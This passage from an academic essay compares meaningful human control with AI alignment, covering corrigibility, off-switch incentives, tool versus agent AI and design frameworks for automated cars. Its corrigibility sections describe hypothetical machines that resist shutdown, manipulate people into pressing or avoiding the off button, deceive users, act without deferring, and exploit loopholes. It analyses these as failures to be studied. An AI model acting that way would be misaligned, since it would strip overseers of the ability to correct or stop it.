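Intent alignment avoids this fault, because a machine that is trying to do *whatever its operator wants* will change its behaviour when it learns that she wants something else. Spizzirri similarly objects to fixed descriptions of values, because he thinks the people around a machine must remain able to revise its values. So the alignment researchers who worry most about change have the views closest to the tracking condition.

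The 2018 definition also requires that a system be *demonstrably* responsive. Most definitions of alignment do not mention evidence, so under them a machine could be perfectly aligned without anyone being able to show it. Worley, however, ends up requiring that the human know enough about the machine to believe that it shares her values.

### Two objections from writers on control

Some writers on meaningful human control deny that it is the same as alignment. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that such control "does not guarantee value alignment", because a controlled system could still pursue harmful ends. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient.

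This support is weaker than it looks. Earlier in the same chapter, Liu and Xu say that meaningful human control ensures that an AI system is aligned with human values. Their reason for the later statement seems to come directly from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say that a system may be under such control while pursuing bad goals. As with the unlawful commander, that is true only if the tracking condition concerns people's actual motives. Even then, Liu and Xu's point does not apply to intent alignment, because a machine can be trying to do what its operator wants even when she wants something bad.

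Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a different point when they deny that systems are under meaningful human control if they do not respond to reasons, even if they are efficient and achieve "some broad and morally worthy human goals". Suppose a hospital robot gives every patient on a ward the standard dose of an antibiotic. The dose happens to suit them all, and they recover. The robot would have given the same dose to a patient who was allergic.

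The robot achieves a worthy goal without tracking anything. It would count as aligned under one of the dozens of definitions that Yampolskiy collects, which requires only that an AI produce good outcomes when people run it. But researchers who want to use a machine in new situations need more than good outcomes in the old ones. If alignment requires the machine to do what it ought to do across the situations it might meet, the robot is not aligned either. So the example shows that tracking differs from getting good results, and most alignment researchers would say that alignment also differs from getting good results.

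### Four test cases

If tracking and alignment were the same, they would never come apart in any case. Four cases test this.

A pilot at a distant base watches a video feed from a drone, chooses the targets and fires. She is careful and holds fire if she sees an ambulance. The drone has no aims of its own, but the system of pilot and drone responds to moral reasons because the pilot does. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, the machine need not respond to values, since "the human elements can do the job".

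Intent alignment does not apply to this drone, because the drone is not trying to do anything. It is aligned with the pilot's instructions only in the sense that a bicycle is aligned with its rider's. If a reckless pilot takes over and fires at everything that moves, the drone will follow his instructions just as well, but the system will no longer track the relevant reasons, even though the drone itself has not changed.

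A defender of the identity claim could answer that the pilot and drone together form an aligned system. We can use "aligned" that way, but the alignment problem would then include choosing pilots, training them and making sure they get enough sleep, which is not the problem alignment researchers set out to solve.

By Christiano's definition, a well-meaning but incompetent machine can be aligned without tracking human reasons. A robot that hands out medicines might try to give each patient what the nurse intends, but mix up two patients with the same surname. It is aligned with the nurse, like the assistant who booked the wrong train, but it does not track her reasons because it has the facts wrong. In the earlier notation, *f* is correct but *m(w)* is not.

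The robot is therefore intent-aligned but fails the tracking condition. Gabriel's six senses of alignment give a different result because they all concern what the machine does. The robot does not do what the nurse meant or what is best for the patients, so it fails by his definitions too.

The distinction affects how the robot should be repaired. Barcodes on patients' wristbands would let it tell patients apart, which would restore tracking without changing its aims. If it had deliberately switched the medicines to finish its round sooner, barcodes would not help.

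Veluwenkamp gives the example of a weapon system that minimises casualties, an aim that does not show who should answer for an unjust death. Suppose first that casualties are all that matters morally. The system then does what it ought to do, so it is value-aligned. It also tracks the relevant normative reasons, provided we accept Veluwenkamp's proposal to leave questions of responsibility to the tracing condition. But if nobody meets that condition, the system is not under meaningful human control. So even if value alignment and tracking were the same, a machine could be aligned without anyone having meaningful control of it.

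Now suppose, more plausibly, that other things matter too. The system can stop an attack by striking a barracks, which would kill ten soldiers, or by cutting the power to a field hospital, which would kill three patients. It chooses the hospital. Most people would condemn this, and the laws of war would prohibit it. The system has not tracked the reason against attacking patients, and it is not value-aligned. Whichever moral view we take, the verdicts on tracking and alignment change together, as we should expect if normative tracking and value alignment are closely related.

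Supporters of the theory who want tracking itself to identify a responsible person would have to say that, even when only casualties matter, the system fails the tracking condition despite being value-aligned.

The head of a secret police force uses an AI to find people who have criticised the government anonymously. The machine acts on what he wants, including what he has not said aloud, and would stop if he changed his mind. This is a clearer example than the unlawful commander's weapon, which could not have spared the civilians even if she had wanted it to. The machine is intent-aligned and tracks his motivating reasons very well, but it is not value-aligned and does not track the normative reasons against persecuting people.

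Some alignment researchers accept this openly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent machines, can safely use their main abilities, and have not lost control to them. He says the problem could be solved in this sense even if a totalitarian regime used the machines mostly for bad purposes. He describes a machine as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. The secret policeman's machine has not gone rogue, because it is doing what he intended.

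Carlsmith's problem also covers fewer systems than the tracking condition does. He thinks people could *avoid* it by never building superintelligent agents. They would still have to ask whether self-driving cars and naval guns responded to the right reasons.

The verdicts on the four cases are as follows, if casualties are all that matters in the third and tracing alone settles who is responsible:

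| Case | Tracks motivating reasons | Intent-aligned | Tracks normative reasons | Value-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with careful pilot | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Does not apply |
| Incompetent robot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Casualty-minimiser | Only if its operator wants this | Only if its operator wants this | Yes | Yes |
| Servant of a bad operator | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Where the identity holds

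Intent alignment and tracking motivating reasons match in the last two cases and differ in the first two. They coincide only when the machine makes the decision and is competent enough to succeed at what it tries to do. As machines become more capable, the difference between trying and succeeding matters less in ordinary tasks. It never disappears entirely, because even a very capable machine can lack a fact that its operator would consider decisive.

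Value alignment and tracking normative reasons differ only in the drone case, where a person does what an aligned machine would otherwise have to do. When a machine acts alone, it is hard to find a difference between them beyond the demand for evidence and the range of situations. Some alignment researchers want a machine to respond to far more than the reasons that arise in one domain, such as driving. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, aligning it with the best scheme for a whole society or the world. The tracking condition is much nearer to the minimalist aim because it has a limited domain and a "reasonable threshold".

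In his account of values, Gabriel suggests that a machine could follow its user's directions within limits, as in John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others. Similarly, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's car follows its driver's near reasons unless they conflict with more distant ones, such as the law.

The other senses of alignment match tracking less closely. A machine that follows instructions to the letter responds to the nearest reason and may ignore the rest. When the passenger's car stops on the motorway, it responds to her request to stop but not to her wish to stay alive.

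A less obvious fault of revealed preferences is that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Gabriel reports this difficulty, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. A man who drives to a certain café every morning may like the coffee, or he may like someone who works there. A self-driving car that has learned either explanation will take him to the right place for now. But if that person takes a job across town, a car that has learned the wrong explanation will take him to the wrong place. A machine can therefore match everything a person has done so far and still not track her reasons. The problem is worst in emergencies, because there is little behaviour to learn from.

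People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have always been poor may come to expect very little. A machine that allocated help according to their choices would give them little, although they have as much reason as anyone to receive more.

Interests match normative reasons well when a choice affects only one person, who has left the decision to the machine. They no longer match when that person wants to decide for herself, as the passenger at the gym did, or when other people are involved. Gabriel gives the example of a society that could prevent violence by punishing an innocent man. Punishing him might be in nearly everyone's interest, but he has a right not to be a scapegoat, and a system that tracked normative reasons would have to respond to that right.

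## Whether tracking needs an aligned machine

A system may be unable to track moral reasons unless the machine in it is aligned, even if tracking is not the same as alignment. Driving, for example, is different from seeing but depends on it.

### The dependence argument

The case for this has four premises:

1. The tracking condition applies to the whole system, not only to the machine.
2. A system's responsiveness to moral reasons can come from the machine's own dispositions, from people who intervene, or from limits on the machine's tasks and surroundings.
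3. As machines act faster, do more kinds of things and become harder to understand, people and limits contribute less.
4. Whatever people and limits do not contribute has to come from the machine, which must therefore be aligned.

It follows that tracking depends more and more on alignment as machines become more capable.

An example with invented numbers shows how a machine has to become more reliable as other safeguards are lost. Suppose delivery robots on ordinary streets would make a serious mistake on 100 of every 1,000 journeys, and the city allows ten. Giving the robots their own lanes prevents 80 of these mistakes, and remote operators stop half of the remaining 20, which leaves ten and meets the threshold. If the robots become too fast for the operators to follow, 20 mistakes are left, and the robots have to become twice as reliable. If they also leave their lanes, all 100 are left,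 and they have to become ten times as reliable.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of tracking. Premise 2 seems complete, since laws and training also matter but take effect through people or limits. The dispute is about the other two premises.

The history of automation gives premise 3 some support. Liu and Xu describe how people first controlled machines directly, with valves and switches, and later by writing the instructions machines followed. Systems that learn from data now often act faster than people can react, and for reasons people struggle to understand. But Liu and Xu do not infer that control must come from the machine. They would let AI decide alone only in routine tasks such as data entry, and would keep it as a support tool in surgery and war.

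Yampolskiy reports a common view that supports both disputed premises. He distinguishes limiting what a machine can do, such as by confining it, from shaping its goals, and says that limits are at best a temporary safeguard. But he deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Limits that could not contain such a machine might still contain a delivery robot for as long as anyone uses it.

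### Redesigning the surroundings

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars, which would reduce how often the cars meet morally difficult situations. Designers can also work on the institutions around a machine, for example by changing how drivers train and qualify for a licence.

Similarly, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman observes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that computers can take over more of a task when its setting is standardised, as a lift shaft is. A lift does not have to recognise children in its path, because the shaft keeps them out. For roads, he imagines regional centres that would manage thousands of cars, much as air traffic controllers manage aircraft, and change speeds to suit the weather. Limits can also restrain people, as on some railways, where equipment prevents drivers from taking curves too fast.

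These examples count against premise 3, which treats three changes in machines as if they all had the same effect. They affect people and limits differently:

| Change in the machine | Effect on people who intervene | Effect on limits |
|---|---|---|
| It acts faster | They have less time to react | Small, since a wall works at any speed |
| It does more kinds of things | They have more to check and know less about each | Large, since every new task may need new limits |
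| It becomes harder to understand | They find mistakes harder to spot | Designers find it harder to choose limits, but a well-chosen limit still works |

Limits therefore become much less effective as machines take on more kinds of tasks. An AI agent that reads email, writes software and books travel has no obvious equivalent of a lane, because people use it for its wide range. Its owner can still restrict which accounts it can open or how much it can spend, but each restriction makes it less useful.

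A capable machine may also find a way round a limit. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who set a program to evolve a design for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The program searched through many designs and found one that technically met the goal, without any aim of outwitting anyone. The better a machine is at such searches, the more unintended solutions its designers have to foresee and exclude.

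Still, delivery robots leave their lanes only if somebody lets them. The city could keep them in their lanes permanently and accept slower deliveries. Premise 3 is therefore partly a prediction about how people will choose to use machines.

### Supertools

Shneiderman also thinks that people can keep control of highly automated machines. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that both can be high. A digital camera, for example, automates much of its work, but the photographer decides what to photograph. A surgical robot automates fine movements, which lets a surgeon cut more precisely. Engineers, by contrast, have often ranked automation on a single scale, where any gain in automation is a loss of human control. A well-known version from 1978, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides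 everything and ignores the human.

In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he calls such devices "supertools" and prefers them to machines designed as teammates or partners. He argues that people must be able to anticipate what a tool will do because they are responsible for what they do with it. They can do this with a navigation program that displays its routes on a map. The Next Web (2022) describes other examples, such as sliders that let listeners adjust the music a program recommends.

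On this view, people often contribute less because designers have left them out. Shneiderman's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots did not learn how to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed. The pilots could have contributed more if they had known about the system, so this kind of decline in human control is reversible.

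However, Shneiderman accepts that people have no time to intervene when an airbag, a pacemaker or anti-lock brakes are working. Such devices need extremely careful design, long testing and monitoring in use. Premise 3 is true of them, and responsiveness has to come from the machine. But it would be odd to say that an airbag must be aligned, because it isn't trying to do anything and needs no information about anyone's values. It only has to inflate in serious crashes and at no other time. Premise 4 is therefore too strong, because a machine with a narrow task can supply its share of responsiveness just by being reliable.

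Shneiderman supports his case mainly with examples. In the best of them, a person can see what the tool proposes before anything irreversible happens, as when a driver looks at a route and rejects it. Someone whose AI agent sends 20,000 messages a day, however, cannot read them all. She could adjust their general tone with a slider, but she would not notice one that betrayed a confidence.

### Whether capable tools remain tools

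Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. He described software as first calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the result to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, calculates the fastest route, but the user is free to ignore it, and tricking her into following it would not serve the program's purpose.

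The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in his book *Superintelligence* that the calculation itself can be dangerous. According to a reading group's discussion of the book, *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, he seems to hold that a powerful enough search for plans is more or less a goal. Suppose a hospital asks a tool for the best way to shorten its waiting list. A weak program might suggest longer opening hours. A stronger one compares many more plans, and might rank highest a plan that discourages the sickest patients from applying, because that would shorten the list fastest. The program has only given advice, but it has already chosen a means. Somebody has to notice the plan's drawback, and the user may not if the program's summary leaves it out.

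The best plan might also be to let the tool act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI may be its user's most effective resource. A tool asked to make the best use of the user's resources could therefore recommend that the user put it in charge.

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition gives firms a reason to remove human checks. If a person's checks take up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed, so a firm that removes the person gains a large advantage. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

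Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can refrain from acting when action would not help. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when to refrain. It is also only about how well the machine performs its task, and someone might prefer a slower tool that she can supervise. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of disaster may delay the shift from tools to agents, but expects that the pressure to switch will remain.

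Companies have since chosen to build agents because their customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that developers could not keep their models docile just by wanting to. Training that makes a model more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent.

In the reading group, some defenders of tools replied that a tool is safer because it does nothing until somebody asks, and that several imperfect precautions can add up to good protection. One suggested giving an AI too little energy to do anything beyond answering the question. Others doubted that people are always the slow part of a process, since people are still quick at some tasks that are hard for machines. The engineer Eric Drexler expects a range of specialised AI services instead of one general agent. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*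 of his work, he hopes such services will help people detect and contain any dangerous agents that someone builds anyway.

These answers make it plausible that people could do a great deal with tools alone, but they give less reason to think that competing firms and armies would settle for tools. A binding agreement might restrain them, and the limits on targets, duration and area in the UN's draft on autonomous weapons are an attempt at one. Without such agreements, premise 3 is probably true of general-purpose agents, though not of machines such as lifts and automated cars in their own lanes.

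### Corrigibility as an alternative

If people and limits cannot do enough, premise 4 requires an aligned machine. Perhaps it would be sufficient for the machine to accept correction. Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if, at a minimum, it

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
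- preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new machines that it builds.

A corrigible machine might have badly mistaken goals, but as long as people can correct it, the whole system can respond to moral reasons that the machine does not recognise. Corrigibility would therefore restore some of the contribution that people make in premise 2.

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid correction. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not solve the problem. Suppose the machine gets a reward of 10 for finishing its task. If it gets only 2 for shutting down when someone presses a button, it does better by keeping people away from the button. If it gets 50, it does better by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

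Soares and colleagues examined a way of making the machine indifferent to the button. It gives each outcome a value *U*:

- *U = U_N* if nobody presses the button;
- *U = U_S + f* if somebody does.

Here *U_N* measures success at the ordinary task and *U_S* measures how well the machine shuts down. The programmers choose the correction *f* so that the expected total is the same whether or not somebody presses the button. The machine then has no reason to give up even a little utility to change the chance that somebody will press it.

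This has two serious faults. Suppose the machine is writing software for a crane, and a version that also stops the crane when someone presses the button would take a minute longer to write. The machine will not spend that minute, because if the crane fails to stop, *f* will compensate for the lower *U_S*.

The other fault appears when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the machine only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the task is worth 10, so *f* would raise the value of shutting down to 10 as well. The machine therefore does better by arranging its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails. If it could not reach the button, it might do something destructive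 to make people press it.

Later proposals have corrected some of these faults. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a version called causal indifference, in which the machine prepares for a possible shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens. Such a machine would spend the extra minute on the crane, but it would have no particular reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt knew of no method that made machines accept correction in every plausible simple example. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a machine the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Critics worry that such a machine would manipulate people into shutting it down, which the paper considers a less serious problem.

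### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the machine a reason to value correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human by her own standards, but it is not sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, in effect disabling its off-switch. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

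Suppose that the action would be worth either +10 or -20 to the human, and that she makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time. If the robot is 60 per cent sure that the action is good, it can expect:

- from acting at once, 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2;
- from asking, 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 - 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = +3.2.

Asking is better because the human blocks most of the bad actions, although she also blocks some good ones. The robot's incentive to leave its off-switch alone is the value of asking minus the value of its best alternative. Here that alternative is switching itself off, so the incentive is 3.2.

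Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure. The same calculation gives +8.5 for acting at once and +7.4 for asking, so the incentive is -1.1. The human now prevents few disasters, and her mistakes outweigh her help. With these numbers, the robot does best to ask if it is between about 33 and 89 per cent sure. Below that range it should switch itself off, and above that range it should act without her.

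| How sure the robot is | Act at once | Ask the human | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | -2 | +3.2 | 0 |
| 95 per cent | +8.5 | +7.4 | 0 |

If the human never made mistakes, asking would never be worse than the alternatives. In the second case, it would be worth 9.5, compared with 8.5 for acting at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this pattern in a version where the human signals her preferences. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but otherwise leaves it alone only if it is uncertain.

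A fixed error rate of 20 per cent is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the machine more reason to ask them in serious cases. They also accept that a machine should sometimes not defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off-switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

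A machine may be confident and wrong. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that an action will turn out well, but actions of this kind turn out well only 60 per cent of the time. It acts at once, and the human loses 2 on average when she could have gained 3.2. She also loses the chance to correct the robot when correction would be most useful. The robot's confidence has to match how often it is right. Making it less sure of everything would not be a good remedy, because it would then ask or switch itself off when it should act.

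It also matters what the machine is unsure about. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and which is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants would do this better. It will study people's reactions to find out, but if they try to switch it off because they do not want to be drugged at all, it will resist, because it is certain of the goal itself. A machine that is correctable in the way its programmers need would have to allow that they may have given it the wrong method of finding out what is good.

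### Whether corrigibility is a kind of alignment

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is trying to benefit the human. The game assumes the machine is already aligned with her intentions and models when it would accept correction, so it does not show that an unaligned machine could be corrigible. Soares and colleagues similarly describe the ideal corrigible system as "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations".

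A simple machine can accept correction without trying to do what anyone wants. A lawnmower, for example, stops when someone presses its switch, and it can't interfere with the switch. Corrigibility becomes hard only when a machine is capable enough to disable the switch, deceive the person who might use it, or build another machine without one. Soares and colleagues advise against trying to block each of these routes while the machine still has reason to look for others, because a more intelligent machine might find one that nobody thought of. They want a machine with no incentive to avoid correction, which means that its goals must be right in at least this respect.

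Carey and Everitt make the relation more exact for the case of shutting down. They call a machine *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it would certainly shut down if the human asked. In symbols, *P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1*, where *H = 0* is her request and *S = 0* means that the machine has shut down.
- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she would be better off with the machine off. If it hides its plans from her, it may break this condition.
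- **Caution:** shutting it down never leaves her worse off on average than a chosen neutral level, so it cannot avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The term *do(H = 0)* means we consider what would happen if she asked, even if she never would. As with Nozick's conditionals, a machine that has obeyed every request could still fail the test.

They call a machine *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever it ought to, whether or not anyone asks it to. They prove that every shutdown-instructable machine is shutdown aligned, but that the reverse is false.

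One example is a chatbot whose user may or may not benefit from talking to it. One version manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what is good for her, works out what she really prefers, and then does the opposite of what she asks. It shuts down exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she now cared about being obeyed, it would still disobey her. A chatbot that followed her instructions without manipulating her would serve her well in both cases.

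Tracking requires a system to respond when people's reasons change. A machine can shut down at the right times now and still leave its user unable to redirect it later, so tracking is closer to shutdown instructability than to shutdown alignment. Like tracking, instructability depends on people as well as the machine. The same chatbot might meet its conditions with an attentive user but not with one who rarely reads its replies.

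So the proof does not show that a corrigible machine must share its user's values. In the simplest case, an obedient machine shuts down at the right times because a vigilant user tells it to, much as a drone holds fire near an ambulance because its pilot is careful. But the machine also has to help her stay vigilant by telling her what she needs to know. Obedience is not enough for this, because the machine must have some idea of what would matter to her.

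Carey and Everitt point out that vigilance and caution both concern what is good for the human, so a programmer could guarantee them only by specifying the human's values exactly. Anyone who could do that could program the machine to pursue those values, and would have much less need to correct it. They suggest ways to approximate vigilance and caution without a full specification. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the user, and the machine could favour actions that are small or reversible. The machine would have to be honest and careful for such methods to work, but it would not need to have solved ethics.

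Premise 4 therefore seems right about general-purpose agents only if "aligned" means no more than that the machine is honest with the people who supervise it and does not resist them. This is part of intent alignment, since supervisors normally want to be able to correct their machines, but it falls well short of value alignment. A machine aligned in this sense could still misjudge most moral questions, as long as people caught its mistakes.

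A system built on corrigibility alone responds to whatever its supervisors care about, even if the supervisor is the head of a secret police. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the system also needs supervisors who recognise those reasons, or rules that prevent it from following some of their orders. Carey and Everitt likewise say that designers must sometimes limit users' control, because users may make harmful requests. They add that more controllable AI would make it easier to hold designers and users accountable, which would help with tracing.

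Correction also takes time. Suppose a corrigible weapon mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. It would stop if the commander told it to, but if it fires within a second, she has no time to give the order. To prevent the attack, either the weapon has to recognise the bus and hold fire, or somebody has to keep the weapon away from places where there are school buses.

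## How researchers have tried to build and measure tracking

Researchers who try to apply the tracking condition in engineering mostly work on the people around a machine and the limits placed on it. A few have tried to make the machine itself respond to reasons, mainly in self-driving cars, and others have studied whether cars already on the road respond to them.

### Four properties to design for

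Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group that includes engineers, designers and philosophers, asked what engineers should build into a system so that it meets the tracking and tracing conditions. They arrived at four properties:

1. The system has a stated domain of morally acceptable use, and the machine stays inside it.
2. The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other.
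3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities.
4. Explicit links connect what the machine does to decisions by people who know they are responsible.

One of their examples is a program that helps an employer decide whom to hire. Candidates answer set questions on video, and the program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned what to look for from interviews with current employees and their performance ratings. The employer sets a pass mark and receives a list of the candidates who reached it, but nobody gets an explanation of the scores.

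To state a domain, the employer would have to say which reasons the system should respect, which might include reducing discrimination and letting candidates decide how they present themselves. Physical boundaries are fairly easy to enforce. A geofence can keep a drone out of an area, and some aircraft have software that stops pilots from exceeding safe flying limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think moral boundaries are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and cannot measure what matters. The researchers therefore want people, not the system itself, to decide when it may leave its domain.

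Compatible representations require more of the machine. A car and its driver can crash because each takes the other to be in control. A hiring program needs a representation of "teamwork" that matches what the employer and the candidates mean by the word. To give machines such representations, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, a form of preference learning from alignment research. A program observes what someone does and infers which goals would explain it. If an employer keeps promoting people who help their colleagues, the program could infer that she values teamwork.

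They doubt that this method is enough, because it assumes people choose rationally, and people depart from rationality in systematic ways. Suppose the employer also tends to promote people who went to her old university, without noticing that she does. The program could infer that she wants more of them and reproduce a bias she would reject if someone pointed it out. So where tracking depends on the machine's model of people's reasons, designers have to use a method from alignment research that still has unsolved problems.

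The requirement about ability and authority comes from work by Flemisch and colleagues on how people and machines share control. It amounts to

*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what they can control. A manager who approves every recommendation without looking at the candidates has full authority but has given up most of her ability to control the outcome. A car that warns its driver only at the last second likewise leaves him with full authority but little ability to control what happens.

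The explicit links mainly support tracing. People making a decision should know that they will be responsible for its effects, and an investigator should later be able to find the decisions that led to an outcome. For example, the employer could log who chose the pass mark and who approved the training interviews.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient. Each comes in degrees, and they offer no general rule for how much is enough. Only the property of compatible representations requires the machine itself to respond to reasons. The other three rely mostly on people and limits, which is reasonable if people really do their part. Suppose the hiring program marks candidates down for their accents. A clear statement of its domain and a complete log would not change the scores, so someone would have to look at the rejected candidates and notice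 the problem.

### Calvert's framework for engineers

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to bring together the versions of the theory that researchers had developed for weapons, cars and hospitals, and derived nine principles from them. Two of these are tracking and tracing. Others include a clear division of control between human and machine, the involvement of everyone with a stake in the system, and regular updating. Redundancy, the principle that a safety-critical system should have a backup for when a component or a person fails, is new to the theory.

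The framework arranges everything that influences a machine on three levels:

- the machine itself, its user and any remote supervisor;
- its designers, the people who train its users, and its immediate surroundings;
- government, regulators and society.

A system can improve through experience, as when a user learns how a machine tends to behave. It can also improve when someone further from its operation intervenes, for example with a software update or a training course.

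An engineer applies the framework in five steps. She identifies the parts of the system, then the people and machines that control it directly, then those who influence it from a distance. Next she works out the chain of control from people to the machine, including any backups. Finally she considers how the machine will meet human intentions and reasons.

Calvert says little about this last step, because it depends on the technical design of the AI, which the framework does not cover. Someone designing a delivery robot would learn from the framework to consult wheelchair users and tell the city who can stop the robot, but not how to make the robot recognise that a person waiting beside a ramp needs to use it. Calvert assumes that a car with AI will follow human reasons better as it learns. That may happen, but a car can also learn to rely on a coincidence, as the husky classifier relied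 on snow.

Calvert found no explicit framework of this kind for healthcare, where a human is usually still clearly in charge. Most surgical robots copy the surgeon's movements, so the surgeon provides the responsiveness to reasons that tracking requires. What the machine tracks will matter more as surgeons let robots carry out parts of an operation alone.

### Scoring a car against human reasons

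Some engineers have tried the step that Calvert leaves out. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated a self-driving car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. To overtake, the car has to cross into the oncoming lane, which the traffic rules in the simulation forbid. The software continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 against the reasons of three people:

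| Person | Reason | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Arrive quickly | More than 10 seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist |
| Cyclist | Ride safely and comfortably | A car closer than 8 metres, especially for more than 5 seconds |
| Policymaker | Keep cars in their lane | A car over the centre line |

Once a limit is passed, the score falls exponentially. If the car has followed closely for *t* seconds, and *t* is more than 10, the driver's score is

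*R = e^(−0.2(t − 10))*.

This drops below 0.7 after just under 12 seconds. When any of the three scores falls below 0.7, the software triggers a search for a new route, and the route planner can then penalize the forbidden lane less than before.

An ordinary controller stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach the goal. The driver's score fell to zero and the cyclist's also fell, while the policymaker's stayed at 1. With the scoring software, the car began to replan after 11.5 seconds, overtook the cyclist, and reached the goal after 18 seconds. All three scores were 1 again once the car was back in its lane.

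Here the machine changes its own behaviour while the driver does nothing. But it responds to distances and times, using limits the designers chose in advance from studies of cyclists and drivers. A driver enjoying the view therefore gets the same score as one rushing to hospital. In the notation used earlier, the car's action varies with the facts *w*, while the reasons *r* stay fixed until somebody changes the settings. The policymaker's formula is just as crude. With the published settings, a car can be about 1.8 metres over the line before the score falls below 0.7, whether the lane is empty or a lorry is approaching, so a different part of the controller has to prevent a collision.

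Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a low score only signals a problem and does not settle whose reason should prevail. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) goes a step further and gives each possible path *T* a single score:

*S(T) = B × Σ wᵢ × (how well T fits person i's reasons)*.

The weight *wᵢ* is each person's importance, and *B* lowers the total if the weights are too unequal. This lets a car rank its options, but somebody has to decide how many units of a cyclist's comfort are worth one unit of a driver's time. Kozlovski's objection was that there may be no common unit.

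### What Tesla drivers reported

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) examined whether existing cars track their drivers' reasons. They used interviews with 103 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version that could also make turns and change lanes off the highway. Both systems require the driver to supervise at all times. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers analysed 99 of them, leaving out four that were in German.

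To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features. For each remark, they asked whether the feature did what Tesla says it does and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. They took the answers to show whether the car had met the manufacturer's and the driver's expectations.

Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did well, with more than 80 per cent of the remarks positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said that emergency braking had saved him from hitting a car he had not seen, but others described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for no reason, or said the system had missed debris on the road. Drivers sometimes disliked a feature even when it worked as Tesla intended. One car braked hard for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, and another kept to its lane but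 passed uncomfortably close to parked cars.

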